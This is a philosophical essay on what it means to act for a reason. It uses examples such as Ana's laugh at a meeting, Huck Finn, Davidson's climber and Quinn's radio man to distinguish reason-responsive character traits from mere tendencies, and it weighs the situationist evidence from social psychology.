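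She then needs another way to distinguish character from mere aversions. She considers whether we have more control over our traits, but very proud people may find it harder to grovel than an arachnophobe finds it to touch a spider. She also considers whether we can change our traits by reasoning, but reasoning can change aversions too. Therapists sometimes help people overcome a fear of flying by asking them to think through the evidence that planes are safe.

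Her own answer depends on a thought experiment in which rats evolve until they can feel humiliation as human beings do. We would then owe them respect, and recoiling from them would be a moral failing. The revulsion might feel exactly as it did before, but there would now be normative reasons against acting on it, and people who can reflect on those reasons ought to take account of them. So an aversion belongs to a person's character if normative reasons of this kind apply to it and the person can grasp them.

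This is a sensible account of which dispositions we may criticise, but it doesn't explain how a disposition works. There are good moral reasons not to laugh at someone's misfortune, and they apply to a giggly person who can understand them. But her giggling may still not respond to those reasons, and if it doesn't, they cannot help to explain it. Goldie's claim that every character trait responds to reasons is therefore too strong if "character" covers everything for which we can criticise people. This doesn't affect the narrower claim that some dispositions respond to the agent's reasons and others do not, which is the distinction that matters for explaining Ana's laugh.

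In Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, decides on reflection that he ought to turn him in, and finds that he can't. In her earlier paper, Fileva says that Huck acts for reasons he doesn't fully realise he has. In the later one, she says that moral reasons certainly apply to Huck, but that there is no evidence he acts on them, and that his refusal comes from an attachment to Jim that he does not endorse. The earlier reading fits the novel better. When men hunting runaway slaves approach the raft, Huck leads them to believe that there is smallpox on board, and they keep away. If he were simply unable to give Jim up, he might have frozen or stammered. Instead, he works out how to keep Jim safe, which suggests that he treats Jim's safety as a reason, even though he believes it is his duty to turn Jim in.

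### Sorting the hard cases

One can sort traits by asking what would change the behaviour. Kindness, the easiest to place, responds to reasons. A kind host offers her guest more food, but stops when she sees that he is full and embarrassed by her offers. A host who presses food on everyone regardless has a habit of feeding people, which isn't kindness even if her guests benefit from it.

Vanity is reason-responsive as well, although the reasons are poor ones. A vain man boasts to be admired, so he will probably stop if he notices his listeners smirking, and he may make a show of modesty in company that prizes it. This is so even if he would deny being vain, because he is responding to the chance of admiration and not to any thought about his own vanity. His feelings may be less flexible than his conduct, since he may be disappointed when a busy man forgets his name even if he knows that the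 man forgets everyone's.

A nervous person may have a reason for searching her bag, but no reason for searching it nervously. Fileva adds that someone could fake nervousness for a reason, perhaps to win sympathy, but then she would not really be nervous. This is good evidence that nervousness is a mere tendency. The same is true of giggliness. If Ana forced a giggle to embarrass her manager, she would have a reason for it, but it would not show that she is giggly.

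Giggly people giggle less at funerals because they have a reason to control their giggling and they act on it, much as they would stifle a cough. They bite their lips, think of something dull or slip outside. This doesn't show that the urge to giggle responds to reasons, since the urge is no weaker when they control it and may well be stronger.

People with phobias also do many things for reasons. A woman who is terrified of flying may study railway timetables and turn down a job overseas. These are intelligent responses to her fear, but the fear itself is a mere tendency, since it usually persists when she learns that planes are safer than cars. Williams distinguished two kinds of inability. Someone who is too frightened to cross the Avon Gorge, a deep ravine in Bristol, treats the fear as a fact to take into account when she decides what to do. Someone who can't betray a friend has an inability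 that is best understood as a conclusion she has reached or could reach by deliberating. Huck's case shows that not every inability of this second kind is such a conclusion, but the distinction fits phobias well.

Compulsive washing is also a mere tendency, though Fileva's argument for this is open to question. She says that nobody could rationally value hygiene so much that they would interrupt dinner to wash their hands again. But someone caring for a very sick relative might sensibly do that. How often a person washes matters less than what would make them stop. The carer would stop if a nurse told her that the danger had passed. The compulsive washer typically continues because she feels driven to, even though she can see that her hands are clean. If she were sincerely convinced that they were still dirty, her washing would be closer to an action done for a bad reason, and the disorder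 would lie in whatever sustained that belief.

Shyness is the least clear of these cases. Fileva treats it as a morally neutral personality trait. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris makes the related point that an honest person presumably values being forthright, whereas an introvert may not value being withdrawn and may even dislike it in herself. A shy woman may want to join a conversation, see that she would be welcome, and still say nothing. Her silence does not follow her reasons. But another woman may stay silent because she expects people to mock her, and speak freely once she discovers that they are friendly. We would call both of them shy, although only the first has a mere tendency. We therefore need to know more about a person than that she is shy to tell which kind of explanation applies.

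### The situationist objection

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people have fairly stable traits. Some philosophers, known as *situationists*, have denied this on the basis of experiments in social psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* traces the debate mainly to Doris and Gilbert Harman. The central situationist claim, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Character and Moral Psychology*, is that people behave less consistently across situations than the usual theories of character predict. Small changes in circumstances seem to make a large difference to what people do, so "she did it because she is kind" may be a poor explanation even when the act was kind.

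Doris argues against the idea that traits are *robust*. On this idea, we can confidently expect an honest person to behave honestly in a wide range of situations, including some that make honesty difficult. As he formulates it in *Character and Consistency*, if a person has a trait, she will show the relevant behaviour, in conditions that call for it, with a probability markedly above chance. He also points out that behaviour is weak evidence of a trait when the situation makes that behaviour easy. If almost everyone at a party is being sociable, we learn little from a guest's chattiness about whether she is an extravert.

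In one of the experiments he relies on, from 1972, the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller left the booth, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her pick up the papers. Only one of the other 25 did. If finding a dime can make so much difference, kindness seems to explain little about whether someone helps.

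The experiment has a poor replication record. Two other teams tried versions of it, in 1974 and 1977, and neither found that the dime made people more helpful. Levin and Isen did get a similar effect in 1975 when they left a stamped letter in the booth and counted how many people posted it. Because the original study had only 41 participants and later results were mixed, it would be unwise to conclude much from it. Other findings are better supported. For example, psychologists have repeatedly found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others stand by and do nothing.

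According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lack of Character*, Doris rejects robust character traits but accepts *local* ones, so that a man may be reliably honest at work and not at home. Harman says that narrow dispositions are not character traits at all. His examples are a person who fears only roller coasters and one who is reluctant to speak in history class but nowhere else. Joel Kupperman replies in *Indispensability of Character* that these seem more like tics or hang-ups, and that there may be traits broader than these but narrower than honesty in every possible situation.

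A defender of traits can also point out that we should expect uneven behaviour from someone who responds to reasons, whereas the scorpion behaves the same way whatever is at stake. In another well-known experiment, people late for an appointment were much less likely to stop for a stranger who seemed unwell. A kind person in a hurry may be thinking of the people waiting for her. She may be wrong to walk on, but her kindness can be real even when another consideration outweighs it.

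This reply does not work for the dime experiment, if the original result was genuine. Finding a coin is no reason to help someone pick up papers, and none of the callers would have offered it as one. Most plausibly, the coin put them in a good mood. As in the case of Abe's promotion, a mood can sometimes explain why a person acted on one reason and not another. The situationists' best evidence is therefore that behaviour varies with things nobody would count as a reason.

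A different reply comes from the American psychologist Walter Mischel, whose book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) had set off the modern debate among psychologists by questioning how consistent people are. He and his colleagues later argued that people are consistent in how their behaviour varies from one kind of situation to another. In a 1994 study, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright reported on children whom observers had watched for many hours at a summer camp. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five kinds of situation, such as when another child teased him or an adult warned him. Two children might be equally aggressive on average, but one might lash out mainly when adults warned him and the other when peers approached him. These *if-then patterns* tended to be stable over the summer. Earlier researchers had averaged behaviour across situations, which hides these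 differences.

William Fleeson has proposed a further compromise, which Fileva finds promising. He suggests that the situation better predicts what someone will do on a single occasion, while personality better predicts how she behaves over time. This reconciles much of the evidence, and few psychologists today accept the original situationist claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But it helps little in explaining a single action, such as why someone laughed in a particular meeting.

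If-then patterns show that people have stable dispositions, but not that those dispositions respond to reasons. "If an adult warns him, he lashes out" could describe a boy who resents what he sees as unfair treatment, or one who reacts by reflex to a raised voice. To tell which, an observer has to ask whether the situations that bring out the behaviour have something in common from the boy's point of view. Luvisotto and Roessler argue that apparent inconsistency often makes sense once we know what else a person cares about. Someone may be generous to his family and stingy with everyone else because he thinks he owes strangers nothing. We may find that view ugly, but it helps us understand why he is generous only to his family.

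Suppose Ana always speaks up for her friend when the team meets alone but never in front of clients. She may keep quiet because she thinks arguing in front of clients would get her friend fired, or because clients make her tongue-tied. The same stable if-then pattern fits both explanations. But if she learned that the client in the room was on her friend's side, she should speak up if the first explanation is right, and would probably still say nothing if the second is.

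## What responding to a reason requires

People can do what they have reason to do without doing it for that reason. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same fair price as everyone else, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He acts *in accordance with* a reason of fairness but not *for* it. Likewise, if Ana's friend badly needed somebody to interrupt the manager and she merely giggled, she helped him by accident.

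Two people can also act for the same reason and do opposite things. A review of Susanne Mantel's *Determined by Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Paul, who is hungry. Because of his hunger, one person gives him food and another eats a sandwich in front of him to make him suffer more. Paul's hunger is a motivating reason for both of them, though it only favours feeding him. So you can't tell whether an agent acted for a reason just from whether her action fits it, and something other than fit must connect the action to the reason.

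### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Davidson thought that the connection was causal. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson first defined an agent's *primary reason* as a pro-attitude, such as a want, towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. A primary reason is therefore a pair of mental states, not a consideration such as "he is humiliating my friend". For example, a man who flips a light switch wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it, but he also unknowingly alerts a burglar. He lights the room intentionally because he has a want and a belief that fit that description of what he does. He has none that fit "alerting a burglar", so he doesn't do that intentionally.

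Ana's loyalty and her old grudge against the manager would each make the laugh reasonable, so having a suitable want and belief is not enough for acting on them. Davidson's answer, as with the two reasons for vacuuming early, is that she acted on whichever one caused the laugh. Some of his opponents said that giving a reason means placing the action in a context or a pattern, but Ana's laugh fits both patterns, so this does not explain what it means to say that she laughed *because* of one and not the other.

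This argument works only if there is no good alternative. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that opponents of the causal view, such as Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon, have found more than one. Sehon, for example, asks which goal best makes sense of what the agent did and what she would have done in different circumstances. Capraru still accepts the causal view, but for another reason. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions and otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence. That is a good argument for some general causal link between reasons and actions, but we can't use it to work out which of Ana's reasons made her laugh.

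### The climber who loses his grip

Even if a reason must be a cause, causing the action is not enough. Davidson gave the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His want and belief caused the movement that they made reasonable, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Ana's laugh could happen the same way if the idea of embarrassing the manager made her so tense that she let out a nervous giggle, which embarrassed him.

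The obvious repair is to require that the want and belief cause the action "in the right way". Speaks describes a modest and a more ambitious defence of this. The modest one compares action to perception. Seeing a tree requires that the tree cause one's experience in the right way, and we can leave scientists to find out what that way is. But Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'.

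The more ambitious defence is to try to say what the right way is. Some actions, usually including moving a hand, are *basic*, meaning that we don't do them by doing something else. For these, the agent's reason has to keep guiding the movement. When she does something by means of a basic action, events must also follow her plan. This gives the right result for the climber. If he were letting go on purpose and the rope caught on his glove, he would shake it free. But if nerves have loosened his hand, nothing guides it in this way.

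The idea of guidance helps less when the agent is fully in control. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, imagines that he half-heartedly intends to go cycling in the summer and mentions this to an acquaintance. She tells him that the local bicycle shop is in trouble and persuades him to buy a bicycle there out of sympathy. His intention to go cycling led to the conversation, so it helped to cause the purchase, but he bought the bicycle to help the shop. A defender of Davidson can say that sympathy guided the purchase and the intention to go cycling did not. That seems right, but it nearly repeats the claim that he bought the bicycle out of sympathy, which the theory was supposed to explain.

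### Dispositions and competences

John Hyman, in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013), claims that recent work on dispositions resolves the dispute over whether explanations of intentional action are causal. He takes wants to be dispositions, so that when someone acts on a want, a disposition manifests itself. In a comparison Schroeder quotes, a soporific drug makes a driver drowsy, so he crashes and knocks himself unconscious. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but not by manifesting its power to send people to sleep. Similarly, the climber's want caused him to let go, but his letting go did not manifest the want. On this view, deviant chains are not peculiar to action and give us no reason to deny that wants are causes.

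Schroeder replies that this covers only half of what Davidson called a reason. Even if wanting to go cycling is a disposition to do things like buying a bicycle, it doesn't follow that beliefs are dispositions to act too. He also objects to very brief dispositions. When a stingy man gives a beggar £50 for the first time in his life, we explain nothing by saying that he had a generous disposition for two minutes. This is a good objection to treating every want as a small character trait. But Hyman could drop the word "disposition" and still hold that a want sometimes produces an action in the normal way and sometimes through an accident, though he has not explained what the normal way is.

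Mantel says more about this, though only for actions done for good reasons. Her example in *Three cheers for dispositions* is Jill, who calls a doctor for the normative reason that Kate is injured. Field (2019), in a review of *Determined by Reasons*, quotes Mantel's view that such an action "manifests the agent's normative competence with respect to that reason". According to Clayton Littlejohn's review of the same book, this competence has three parts:

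- an ability to form accurate beliefs about the situation (Jill notices that Kate is hurt)
- an ability to be moved to do what the reason favours (she wants to get help)
- an ability to do what one is moved to do (she rings the right number).

All three must be at work in the action. The climber may see his situation accurately, but when nerves make him let go, he is not exercising any ability to do what he is moved to do.

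The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two doubts. One is that a person might respond to a certain kind of reason just once, with no disposition to do so again. Mantel replies that the person may have the disposition, though stronger ones nearly always suppress it. But, as the reviewer says, she might lack it entirely, and we would still want to say that she acted for that reason. The other doubt is that explaining a response to a reason by a disposition to respond to such reasons isn't very informative. This resembles the complaint that opium's "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain why it puts people to sleep. The doubt is only partly fair to Mantel, since dividing the competence into parts helps us see how people can fail. Someone might not notice that Kate is hurt, might notice and not care, or might care and panic.

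### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza make a similar division between *receptivity*, the ability to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the ability to choose and act in accordance with the reasons one recognises. Their subject is moral responsibility, but other philosophers now use these terms more widely. Fischer and Ravizza apply both terms to what they call a *mechanism*, the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To find out how responsive a mechanism is, we imagine the same process at work in other situations and ask what the agent would do.

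Receptivity to reasons requires recognising them in a comprehensible pattern. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) adapts an example in which Eric treats a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he would see no such reason at $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000, he hasn't understood why a high price counts against buying. Someone who knows a person's values and beliefs should be able to make sense of which considerations she treats as reasons.

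Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three grades of responsiveness:

- *Strong*: whenever there is sufficient reason to do something else, the agent recognises it and acts on it.
- *Weak*: there is at least one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do something else and acts on it.
- *Moderate*: the agent recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a comprehensible pattern, and there is at least one possible situation in which she acts on a sufficient reason to do something else.

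They think that responsibility requires the moderate grade. The strong grade is too strict a requirement, because someone who goes to the cinema knowing that she ought to revise for an exam doesn't meet it, but is still responsible for going. The weak grade is too weak a requirement, because Eric could meet it even if $1,000 were the only price at which he would turn down the ticket.

The moderate grade sets a strict standard for recognising reasons and a lenient one for acting on them. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports an objection from Alfred Mele, who thinks the second standard is too lenient. Mele imagines a man with such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house for years. He won't go next door even for his daughter's wedding, but he would leave if the house caught fire. That one possibility makes him reactive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, yet it is hard to believe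 he has much control over staying at home. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one situation in which the agent would act differently.

Coates and Swenson prefer to treat reactivity as a matter of degree. They compare two people who promise to collect a friend from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is depressed and can't get off the couch, while Thomas wants to watch a film he has already seen many times. Both would leave home if there were a fire or someone offered them a million dollars. But Marcia might need an incentive nearly that strong, whereas Thomas would probably have gone if a friend had offered him $50. The less we have to change the situation before a person acts on a sufficient reason, the more reactive she is. This is more useful for explaining behaviour than a single threshold, because a person's reasons can then explain some of what she does even when fear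 or illness explains a good deal.

A severe phobia mainly affects reactivity. The man in Mele's example knows that his daughter's wedding is a reason to go out, and would recognise a funeral or a medical appointment as one too, but hardly anything gets him to leave the house. Compulsions often affect reactivity too, as with Fileva's hand-washer, who washes her hands even though she can see that they are clean.

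Giggliness usually fails at an earlier step. Ana may understand why she ought not to giggle, but the process that makes her giggle does not involve recognising reasons. If she stifles the giggle, she uses a different mechanism, self-control. It therefore helps to talk about mechanisms as well as people, since Ana is receptive and reactive to reasons in most of what she does, but not in her giggling.

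### What she would have done and why she did it

All these definitions depend on what the agent would do in other possible situations. Philosophers call this the *modal* view of responsiveness. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) illustrates it with Emma, who is playing a video game. If her best friend rang and needed her to drive him to hospital, she would stop. This makes her playing responsive to reasons even if the phone never rings.

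Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, defends a rival view he calls *explanationism*. On this view, an action is a response to a reason if the reason explains it in the right way, whatever the agent would have done in other circumstances. Both sides agree that the link between reason and action must not be accidental. On the modal view, this means that the two go together across a suitable range of possible situations, while explanationists think whether the link is accidental depends on why the agent actually acted as she did.

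A type of case that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 helps to distinguish the two views. In the version in *Explanationism about Freedom and Orthonomy*, Niklaas weighs the reasons for and against leaving his partner, and leaves because he loves someone else. He doesn't know that a rival has put a chip in his brain that would have made him leave if he had decided to stay. The chip made his departure inevitable, but it never did anything, so it doesn't explain why he left. Niklaas left for a reason, although he would have left even if his reasons had favoured staying.

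Supporters of the modal view can reasonably reply that the chip would have replaced Niklaas's deliberation with another process. Without the chip, the same deliberative process might well have led him to stay if he had had better reasons to. Heering calls such a device a *mask*, because it hides a pattern we would otherwise expect to see. He argues that the reply does not work for every mask, since some are in the agent's own psychology and we cannot simply imagine them away.

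A pattern can also exist with no real connection behind it, which Heering calls a *mimic*. For example, a guardian angel might stop Ana from giggling whenever this would hurt her friend, but have no need to step in during the meeting. Ana's giggling would then match her friend's interests perfectly across many possible situations, but she would not be giggling for his sake. One could again exclude the angel by looking only at the process inside Ana, but Heering argues that we know to exclude it because we have already seen that it has nothing to do with why she giggled.

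Another pair of cases, from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, involves no outside interference. Frank and Insensitive Frank each shoot an enemy out of revenge. Frank would have held back if he had learned that his enemy had five children to support. Insensitive Frank would have fired anyway. On the modal view, only Frank is responsive to reasons, though both shootings seem to have come about in the same way. Sartorio argues that the causes differ, because the *absence* of dependent children is a cause of Frank's shot but not of Insensitive Frank's. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* replies that this lets in too many causes. If someone spends the weekend at home, the causes would include both the absence of interesting films and the absence of brutal intruders driving her out. The paper instead defends the modal view by arguing that facts about what Frank would have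 done can explain his action, because they give information about its causes.

Sartorio's cases raise two easily confused questions, namely how many kinds of reason a man responds to and whether he acted for a particular reason. The first depends on what he would do in other situations, and here the two Franks clearly differ. But both shot for revenge, and presumably even Insensitive Frank would have lowered the gun on finding that he had the wrong man. The second question depends on what explains this particular shot. The explanationist therefore gives the better account of acting for a reason on a single occasion, while the modal account better describes a reason-responsive disposition.

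Explanationists still have to say what it takes for a reason to explain an action in the right way, which is the problem Davidson faced with the climber. Heering suggests that the explanation must be unified. If two friends meet at a station by chance, each friend's presence has a separate explanation, but if they had arranged to meet, a single explanation would cover both. Similarly, Heering thinks that when someone acts for a reason, a single explanation can show why she did the very thing she had reason to do.

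He applies this idea to a variation on Davidson's case. Miriam discovers that her climbing partner is plotting to drop her into a crevasse, and this makes her so nervous that she drops him. She had a reason to drop him, but she did what it favoured only by accident. But the plot helps to explain both why she had the reason and why she dropped him. Unity must therefore require more than a common origin, and it is hard to say how much more without relying on our existing sense of what it is to act for a reason.

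### When the agent's own account is wrong

One way to find out why someone acted is to ask her. Schroeder thinks people have a special authority about their own reasons, which the causal view cannot account for. He can't observe how his wishes combined to make him buy a bicycle, so if his reason was whichever wish caused the purchase in the right way, he might not know what it was. Davidson also held that we usually know our reasons without needing evidence, but he allowed that we are sometimes wrong. People can fail to recognise a reason that moved them or sincerely cite one that did not.

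Nomy Arpaly's reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, in her book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), illustrates the first mistake. Huck regards his failure to turn Jim in as a weakness. Some philosophers largely agree with him about his motives and say he acts from sympathy rather than for a reason. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself. They speak the same way, believe the same superstitions and are equally ignorant, and Huck increasingly treats Jim as he would any other friend. He even apologises to Jim, to his own surprise. Huck never reflects on any of this, so he doesn't realise he is responding to a good reason when he protects Jim. Littlejohn notes that Mantel's theory can accommodate such cases, because she thinks we can act for good reasons without believing they are good.

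Sympathy might also explain what Huck does. If he were only reacting to Jim's distress, he should find it easier to betray Jim when Jim is not there. But Jim is locked up elsewhere when Huck writes to tell Jim's owner where he is, and Huck tears up the letter. This supports Arpaly's view but doesn't prove it, because Huck has been remembering Jim's kindness, and memories can arouse sympathy too.

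The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson give a well-known example of the second mistake in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical and lay in a row, and people tended to prefer those further to the right. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. When asked to explain their choices, people mentioned features of the stockings, such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly about position, nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which means sincerely giving an explanation that isn't true.

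The experiment may show less than it seems to. Ben Newell and David Shanks point out that people probably examined the stockings one pair after another and compared each with the last. If the later pairs seemed better, "it has a finer knit" could be an accurate report of what a shopper had in mind. Position would then be an explanatory reason, because it affected how the stockings seemed to her, while the finer knit would be her motivating reason even though it was an illusion. She would be wrong about the stockings and about why they seemed different, but right about why she chose them. The study was also small, and the choice did not matter to anyone. Its results justify checking what people say about their reasons, but not ignoring what they say.

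### Changing the reason

In the stocking experiment, the quality of the goods stayed the same while their position varied. An observer can similarly test whether someone is responding to a reason by keeping the trigger the same, changing the reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

In Ana's case, the trigger is the manager shouting at a colleague in front of the team, and the supposed reason is that he is humiliating her friend. A good test should involve the same friend, because his stricken face may have set off her giggling. If the manager shouted at someone Ana hardly knows instead, the trigger might change along with the reason. Suppose her friend tells her before the next meeting that her laughter only makes the manager treat him worse afterwards. The manager then shouts at him as before, and he looks just as miserable. If Ana laughed out of loyalty last time, she should now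 stay silent or find another way to help. If she is merely giggly, she will probably laugh again or have to struggle not to.

The observer can also remove the trigger while keeping the reason. If the manager humiliates the friend in an email to the whole team, there is no tense silence to set off a giggle, but a loyal friend still has a reason to act. If Ana writes back to correct the facts, that is further evidence of loyalty.

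The test works only if Ana believes the reason has changed. If she thinks her friend is being brave and secretly wants her help, she may laugh again out of loyalty. Silence is also ambiguous, because a giggly person who cares about her friend may stifle her laughter for his sake. Her silence would then show that her self-control responds to the reason, but not that her giggling does, so the observer needs to look for signs of effort.

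Ana's grudge against the manager causes a different problem. Once her friend has warned her, she may laugh anyway out of spite, but that would not show that spite was her reason the first time. The grudge may have played no part then, just as the chip in Niklaas's brain played no part in his decision to leave. The observer could try to remove the grudge too, perhaps by waiting until Ana and the manager have made up, but people have many motives and nobody can vary them all one at a time. Ana's behaviour in later meetings is also only indirect evidence about the first one, when she may have acted out of character.

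Even a long series of such tests would not show why Ana helps her friend. If she always acts in his interests and changes what she does as soon as those interests change, she is clearly sensitive to how he is doing. She may be sensitive to it because she cares about him, or she might just feel an urge to step in whenever he is in trouble, while seeing nothing good in doing so.

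## Why an urge alone does not make an action intelligible

Suppose that Ana has only the urge to step in, and would not miss the urge if it went away. The urge caused her laugh, and in that sense explains it. Whether the urge also makes the laugh intelligible depends on which of three meanings of "intelligible" we use.

- *Predictable*: we could have seen the action coming. Anyone who knew about Ana's urge could have done so.
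- *Having a point*: we can see what the agent saw in doing it. If Ana thought that laughing would turn the manager's anger away from her friend, we can see the point, even if we think it was a silly plan.
- *Justified*: normative reasons favoured the action, whether or not the agent knew about them.

An action can be predictable, have a point for the person doing it, or be justified, without being all three. A compulsive hand-washer is very predictable but may see no point in washing again. A woman who murders her uncle for his money acts with an obvious point, although nothing justifies the murder and people may not have expected it. A man who switches on a radio for no reason may be just in time to hear a flood warning, in which case there was a good reason to switch it on, but it wasn't his reason. When philosophers deny that an urge alone makes an action intelligible, they mean that it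 doesn't show what point the person saw in the action.

### The saucer of mud and the radios

In *Intention*, Anscombe asks whether a person can want just anything. She imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything; he just wants it. We would then try to find out what he thinks is desirable about it. The mud might be a symbol of something, or he might find it delightful or want something to call his own. Anscombe calls such an answer a *desirability characterisation*. If the man rejects every suggestion, we no longer understand what he means by saying he wants the mud.

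The answer doesn't have to be respectable. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my good", and Anscombe thinks we can ask him what is good about evil. He could answer that good is slavish and that he keeps his freedom by rejecting it. We can see the point of this answer without agreeing with it.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn gave a more extreme example in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else. The state might help explain what causes him to turn on a particular radio, but Quinn says "it does not make the act sensible".

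Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, stipulate that the radio man would enter a room if he believed there were radios in it, but not if he believed they were wired up with explosives. He is therefore not just twitching, since he can find means to an end and react to reasons *against* turning on a radio. But he has nothing that he would count as a reason *for* turning one on.

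Applied to intelligibility, Quinn's argument goes like this:

1. To make an action intelligible is to show what the agent saw in its favour.
2. A state that only disposes someone to act does not show that she saw anything in the action's favour.
3. Therefore, a desire makes an action intelligible only if it is more than a disposition to act.
4. What it needs in addition is an evaluation of the thing desired, for example as pleasant, interesting or useful.

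Boswell (2018) points out in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* that Quinn was mainly asking what makes an action rational, so the argument here is an adaptation of his. Its last step does not follow from the others, because something other than an evaluation might supply what the disposition lacks.

The conclusion is close to the *guise of the good*. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, defines this as the thesis that we can want something, or do it intentionally, only if and because it seems good to us in some respect. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, begins with Aristotle's remark that every action is thought to aim at some good, and traces the phrase to Aquinas. "Good" here covers anything that could seem to the agent to count in favour of the action, not only moral goods, so a nap or a second helping can qualify.

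### Doing something because it is bad

The claim that we understand an action by seeing what the agent saw in its favour is more controversial than it looks, because "in its favour" suggests approval, and people do things they disapprove of. *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (Kirwin, 2023) describes someone who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt. The speaker may admit that this makes the remark thoroughly bad, but anyone who knows what spite is can still understand why she made it.

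Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that philosophers had tied wanting something too closely to thinking it good. He thought each could occur without the other. Someone who is exhausted or in despair may see how much good he could do and have no inclination to do it, while someone who is furious or envious may simply want to do harm. According to Orsi, Bernard Williams also distinguished the two, holding that it takes an "extra step" to go from wanting something to thinking of it as good.

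In a passage Raz quotes, David Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square" who does nothing intentionally unless he thinks it desirable. Velleman grants at most that people *treat* some feature of an action as if it made the action good, which they can do while believing that it doesn't. His favourite case is despair, which he regards, according to Fremstedal (2023), as almost a paradigm of doing evil for its own sake. Someone who has given up on himself might choose the worse of two options because it is worse. Velleman also finds Anscombe's Satan too tame, because a devil who rejects the good as slavish is still looking for something worth having.

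Kieran Setiya argues against the thesis. In his view, a person acts for a reason if she can explain what she is doing and why, even if she does not think that her explanation counts in favour of doing it. The woman who makes the cutting remark meets this condition, since she can say "I said it because it would hurt him".

A defender of the guise of the good will probably reply that the woman expects some satisfaction from hurting him, or thinks he deserves it. Malicious people do tend to believe that their victims deserve it, but she need not believe this. And she will enjoy hurting him because she wants him to be hurt, so her enjoyment cannot explain why she wants it.

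These cases show that we can see the point of an action even if the agent doesn't approve of it. They don't show that an urge is enough. The spiteful woman can say that the remark attracts her because it will hurt, and the man in despair can say that he chose the worse option because it was worse. The radio man can say only that the radio was off. That seems to satisfy Setiya's condition, because it explains what he is doing and why, but it doesn't help us understand him. Setiya can accept this if he allows that people sometimes act for reasons without seeing any point in what they do. His account would then explain what it is to act for a reason, but not what makes an action intelligible.

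### Tearing up a photograph

Some actions seem to make sense even though the agent isn't trying to achieve anything. Rosalind Hursthouse describes several in *Arational Actions* (1991). In her best-known example, Jane, in a wave of hatred for Joan, tears at a photograph of Joan and gouges holes in the eyes. Jane does this intentionally, and she wouldn't do it to a photograph of somebody else. But she doesn't think it will injure Joan, and Hursthouse denies that Jane must see any good in it. Jumping for joy and ruffling the hair of someone you love are gentler examples.

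A desire to relieve her feelings wouldn't explain why Jane goes for the eyes, and someone in a rage is seldom thinking about how to calm down. People do sometimes hit a cushion for relief, perhaps on a therapist's advice.

Jane still differs from the radio man, because she sees Joan as hateful, and we know what it is like to hate someone and have only her picture within reach. Tearing the photograph makes sense because it expresses this view of Joan, although it has no further point. Her action therefore involves an evaluation of Joan, but not of tearing the photograph.

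Hursthouse's examples count against the thesis that we see some good in everything we do intentionally, but not against the narrower thesis that we see some good in everything we do for a reason, because Jane doesn't tear the photograph for a reason. They do suggest that an action can be intelligible either because the agent saw some point in it or because it expresses an emotion we can understand.

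### What the radio man lacks

The other premise in Quinn's argument is that a mere disposition to act cannot show the point of acting. In *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, Copp and Sobel (2002) argue that the radio man is a poor test of this because Quinn says so little about him. They are criticising T. M. Scanlon, who used the example to argue that wanting something usually involves a tendency to see something good or desirable about it.

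Copp and Sobel offer two ways to fill in the story. In one version, the man's arm shoots out and turns the knob whenever he walks past a radio. They agree that he doesn't want to turn on radios in that case, just as we don't normally want to blink. But they deny that an evaluation is what's missing. If he also kept thinking how nice it would be if every radio nearby were on, he would have an obsessive thought as well as an uncontrollable arm, and might sensibly seek treatment for both.

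They think the radio man lacks the other dispositions that normally go with a desire. Someone who wants coffee ice cream will think about it, notice which shops sell it, plan how to get some and object if people get in the way. If the radio man has enough dispositions like these, he wants to turn on radios, whether or not he thinks it is good to do so. He may deny having any such desire, but an ex-smoker who still longs for a cigarette may do the same, meaning only that he doesn't endorse the longing.

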